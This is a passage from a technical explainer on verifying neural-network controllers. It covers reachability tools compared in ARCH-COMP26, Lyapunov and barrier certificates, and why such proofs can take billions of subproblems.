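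Each box also contains states that the system cannot reach, and the next step includes them in its calculation. Suppose g rotates the plane by 45 degrees and the initial set is the square [−1, 1]². After one step the true set is the same square standing on a corner, and the smallest box around it is √2 times as wide. Each further step widens the box by another factor of √2. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide as the initial square. Every bound was as tight as a box allows, so the error comes from reducing the set to a box between steps, which discards the relation between the two coordinates.

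The verifier can avoid this by bounding all eight steps as one function. Linear bounds are exact for a rotation, so the error disappears. With a neural policy, though, the combined function contains eight copies of the network. The computation needed to bound every hidden neuron grows roughly with the square of the depth, and the relaxation errors of the copies accumulate. The other remedy is to split the initial set into small pieces and follow each one separately.

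### What the reachability tools can do

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, tests this kind of proof. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 benchmarks, using the same hardware. CROWN-Reach, from the developers of α,β-CROWN, bounds the policy with CROWN or α-CROWN and the physical system with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error interval. It combines the two symbolically, so it keeps more of the relation between variables than a box would. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which are sets that can have curved edges. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the physical system and ordinary zonotopes for the network, while immrax propagates intervals or polytopes using CROWN.

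In the adaptive cruise control benchmark, a car follows another that suddenly slows down. The tool has to prove that for 5 seconds, or 50 control decisions, the gap never falls below 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. All four tools proved this in 3.2 seconds or less, and the differences between them show up on the harder benchmarks.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
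| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 412 s | 135 s | not verified |
| Navigation, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | smaller initial set only |
| CartPole | smaller initial set only | unknown | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | no result | smaller initial set only |

The quadrotor has 12 state variables, of which six vary in the initial set. CROWN-Reach cut that set into 1,024 pieces and needed almost an hour, about a hundred times as long as CORA. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the set by a factor of 100 in each of the six directions. On the double pendulum, CROWN-Reach found a proof and CORA did not. Good linear bounds on the network evidently do not guarantee the best result. How a tool represents sets between steps seems to matter at least as much, since the networks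 are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

Long horizons remain a serious problem. The CartPole controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the property concerns the period from 8 to 10 seconds, so a proof has to follow 500 decisions. No tool verified the full initial set. CORA verified a smaller set, with every side cut to 40 per cent of its original length, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the volume. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps make the bounds steadily looser.

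The docking benchmark is hard to verify because its property is nonlinear, even though its dynamics are linear and its controller, trained by reinforcement learning, has only two hidden layers. The property limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target, and both speed and distance are square roots of sums of squares of the state variables. CORA's reachable set grew out of control, although its simulations looked stable.

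The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but the first was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the second with a method that updates the weights using whole sets of states. The second controller was about 180 times as fast to verify as the first with CORA, and about six times as fast with CROWN-Reach.

### Lyapunov functions

A reachable set covers a limited time. A Lyapunov function can cover all future time with a condition on a single step. It assigns each state a number V(x), comparable to energy, which is zero at the equilibrium x* where the system should settle and positive everywhere else. If every step reduces V by at least a fixed fraction κ,

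V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x),

then after t steps V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so the state converges to x*. With κ = 0.1, less than 1 per cent of the initial value remains after 50 steps.

The condition has to hold wherever the trajectory goes, so the proof also needs a region that trajectories cannot leave. Li and colleagues take the states in a box B with V(x) < ρ. For every x in B, the verifier must show that either

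V(x) ≥ ρ,

or both

F(x) = (1 − κ)V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))) ≥ 0  and  f(x, π(x)) lies in B.

The first alternative exempts states outside the region from the decrease condition. Without it, the verifier would have to prove the decrease over the whole box, which often fails even when V is a valid certificate for a smaller region. If the proof succeeds, all states with V(x) < ρ belong to the region of attraction, the set of starting points from which the system converges to x*.

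F is an ordinary margin, computed by a graph that contains the controller once, the dynamics once and the certificate twice. Bounding this graph as a whole gives much tighter results than bounding its parts separately. Suppose the dynamics are f(x, u) = 1.2x + u, the controller is π(x) = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), which equals −x, the certificate is V(x) = |x|, and κ = 0.5. For states from 0.5 to 1, 1.2x lies between 0.6 and 1.2 and u between −1 and −0.5. If these are bounded separately, the next state could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.7. Its V could be as high as 0.7, while (1 − κ)V(x) could be as low as 0.25, so the proof fails. Backward linear bounds instead express both 1.2x and u in terms of the same x, which gives a next state of 0.2x. Then F(x) = 0.5x − 0.2x = 0.3x, which is at least 0.15.

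F is always zero at the equilibrium x*, so no lower bound there can be strictly positive. Verifiers therefore allow a tiny tolerance or exclude a small neighbourhood of x*.

For continuous time, the rate of change of V replaces the difference between two steps:

∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ −κV(x).

Li and colleagues extend the graph with nodes that compute the gradient by the chain rule, then bound the enlarged graph as usual. Their worked example is the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with two state variables. Their theorem requires the decrease only in a shell c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂, and the motion must never point outwards where this region meets the faces of the box. Under these conditions, every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ reaches V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there.

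### Barrier functions

When the aim is to avoid danger and not to reach a target, a barrier function is enough. It is a function h that is non-negative on a set of safe states and satisfies

∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x)

throughout that set, for some α > 0. The function may decrease, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it can never cross it.

For the car, let d be the distance to the wall and v the speed. Let h = d − v²/10, the distance left over after an emergency stop. While the car brakes, d and v²/10 both fall at rate v, so h stays constant and the condition holds. While it coasts, h falls at rate v, so the condition holds only if v ≤ αh. With α = 1 per second and a speed of 20 metres per second, the car may coast at 100 metres, where h is 60, but must brake at 50 metres, where h is 10. Like the 10-metre rule, this condition applies to single decisions, but it also accounts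 for what happens after them.

Li and colleagues also treat control barrier functions, which require that in every safe state some available action satisfies the inequality. If the dynamics are linear in the action and the available actions form a polytope, the verifier needs to check only the polytope's corners. Such a proof shows that a safe action exists but not that the policy picks one, so the system still needs a component that overrides unsafe choices.

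Certificates turn a question about infinitely many steps into a sign condition over a box, the kind of problem α,β-CROWN already solves. But someone has to find V or h first. Marzari and colleagues note that if these are also neural networks, the verification burden shifts rather than disappears.

### From seconds to days

The competition benchmark lsnc consists of Lyapunov conditions of this kind. Zhou and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved the same 40 instances with and without clipping, which discards parts of the input box that a bound has already settled. Complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by a factor of 27, from 142,293,985 to 5,334,421, but the total time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds because each subproblem took about 20 times as long. Another tool, PyRAT, proved only 15 of the instances.

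Zhou and colleagues then tried three much harder stability tasks, each with a three-day limit. Two concern a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. The table gives the time and the number of subproblems.

| Method | Quadrotor-2D | Quadrotor-2D, larger region |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN without clipping | timed out | timed out |
| Relaxed clipping | 209,504 s; 2,630,043,050 | timed out |
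| Complete clipping | 78,818 s; 1,112,917,436 | 104,614 s; about 1.47 billion |

Complete clipping reduced the time for the first task from 58 hours to 22 and was the only method to finish the second, in 29 hours. On lsnc, it had to make up for processing subproblems much more slowly. On Quadrotor-2D, it processed slightly more subproblems per second than relaxed clipping (about 14,100 against 12,600). These results are the clearest evidence that tighter bounds can determine whether a closed-loop proof is feasible, although they come from only one controller per task.

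The third task is a cartpole, which Zhou and colleagues also count among the problems that existing verifiers could not solve. The verifier checks a Lyapunov condition over a box that extends 4.8 units either side of zero in one state variable, 3.6 in another and 13.2 in the other two. Two other benchmarks named CartPole pose different problems. The CartPole policy benchmark tests single decisions under sensor noise, and the ARCH-COMP benchmark has its own controller and a fixed time horizon.

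None of the long runs would fit into the annual verification competition's limit of six hours per benchmark. Under the 2026 rules (Ladner and colleagues), verifiers earn points for solved instances but not for speed, so scores on the control benchmarks lsnc_relu and cersyve cannot show a difference in runtime like that between 22 and 58 hours. The 2026 competition's new specification format does allow a property to apply the same network more than once, as a Lyapunov condition does with V. The old format could not express this, so benchmark authors had to merge everything into a single network. The new format also allows nonlinear operations.

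### Why six variables can take a billion subproblems

The size of the region is the main reason. For Quadrotor-2D, the box extends at least 12 units on either side of zero in every variable, and almost 89 in one of them. A step-wise policy property covers only a small neighbourhood of one state.

The shape of the region also makes verification harder. Zhou and colleagues check the condition only where V lies in a thin shell, from 0.2 to 0.20001 for Quadrotor-2D and the cartpole, and from 2.0 to 2.1 for the larger quadrotor region. The rest of the box satisfies the property automatically, but the verifier still has to prove that V is outside the shell there. Boxes that the shell passes through are the hardest to settle. If the verifier halves each of the six inputs six times, it gets 64 slices per input and 64⁶, or 69 billion, boxes. A surface through them crosses on the order of 64⁵, or 1.1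 billion. With four inputs, the same calculation gives about 260,000. These counts are rough, since a real search splits unevenly, but they show how six inputs can produce numbers of the size in the table.

It also suggests that clipping helps so much because the verifier can discard the part of a box where V is clearly outside the shell, without having to halve the box repeatedly.

The thin shell also limits what the proof establishes. By the theorem that Li and colleagues give, trajectories inside the region cannot escape if V decreases across the shell and the condition on the faces of the box holds. To show that the trajectories go on to the equilibrium, the verifier would have to check the remaining values of V, down to a small neighbourhood of x*.

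Training has a large effect on whether verification succeeds. The usual approach, counterexample-guided synthesis, searches for states that violate the condition and adds them to the training data. Li and colleagues instead include the verifier's bounds in the training objective, and report that the resulting 2D quadrotor model was five times as fast to verify. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), the source for details of Zhou and colleagues' control tasks, trains in two stages. The first estimates the region of attraction, and the second uses counterexamples. After the first stage alone, the cartpole and quadrotor controllers always passed a trajectory-based check but never passed either of the other two. With the second stage alone, they passed none of the three. The successful proofs therefore concern controllers and certificates designed with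 verification in mind, and an ordinary policy of the same size could be much harder to verify.

### What the proofs assume about the system

All of these guarantees are about the model f. If the real vehicle is heavier or its motors respond more slowly than in the model, the proof does not apply to it.

A verifier can allow for some error by treating it as a disturbance w, an additional input that may take any value within given limits. Li and colleagues require

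V(f(x, w)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w),

where f now includes the controller and ψ(w) is at most ν. If ν is no more than κρ, a state with V(x) ≤ ρ leads to one with V at most (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ, so the system stays in the region. The guarantee is weaker, because the state may keep moving around inside the region instead of settling. It also takes more computation, since each component of w adds a dimension to the box. Benchmarks often keep such errors tiny. The unicycle task in ARCH-COMP allows the acceleration to be off by no more than 0.0001.

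The timing of the controller is another assumption. Real controllers usually read the state at intervals and hold their output until the next reading. Suppose a system obeys ẋ = u and the controller sets u = −25x. With continuous feedback, x decays rapidly to zero, but with a reading every 0.1 seconds, each step multiplies x by 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 and the system diverges. A property can also hold with sampling and fail with continuous feedback. On ARCH-COMP's single pendulum, the three tools that modelled the sampling proved the property, while immrax, which models the feedback as continuous, found a trajectory that violates it.

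ARCH-COMP's vertical collision-avoidance benchmark also models a pilot. Networks advise the pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot may respond with any of several accelerations. CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved that an aircraft with an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second avoids the other aircraft if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration. They found a violation when the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the two aircraft closer together.
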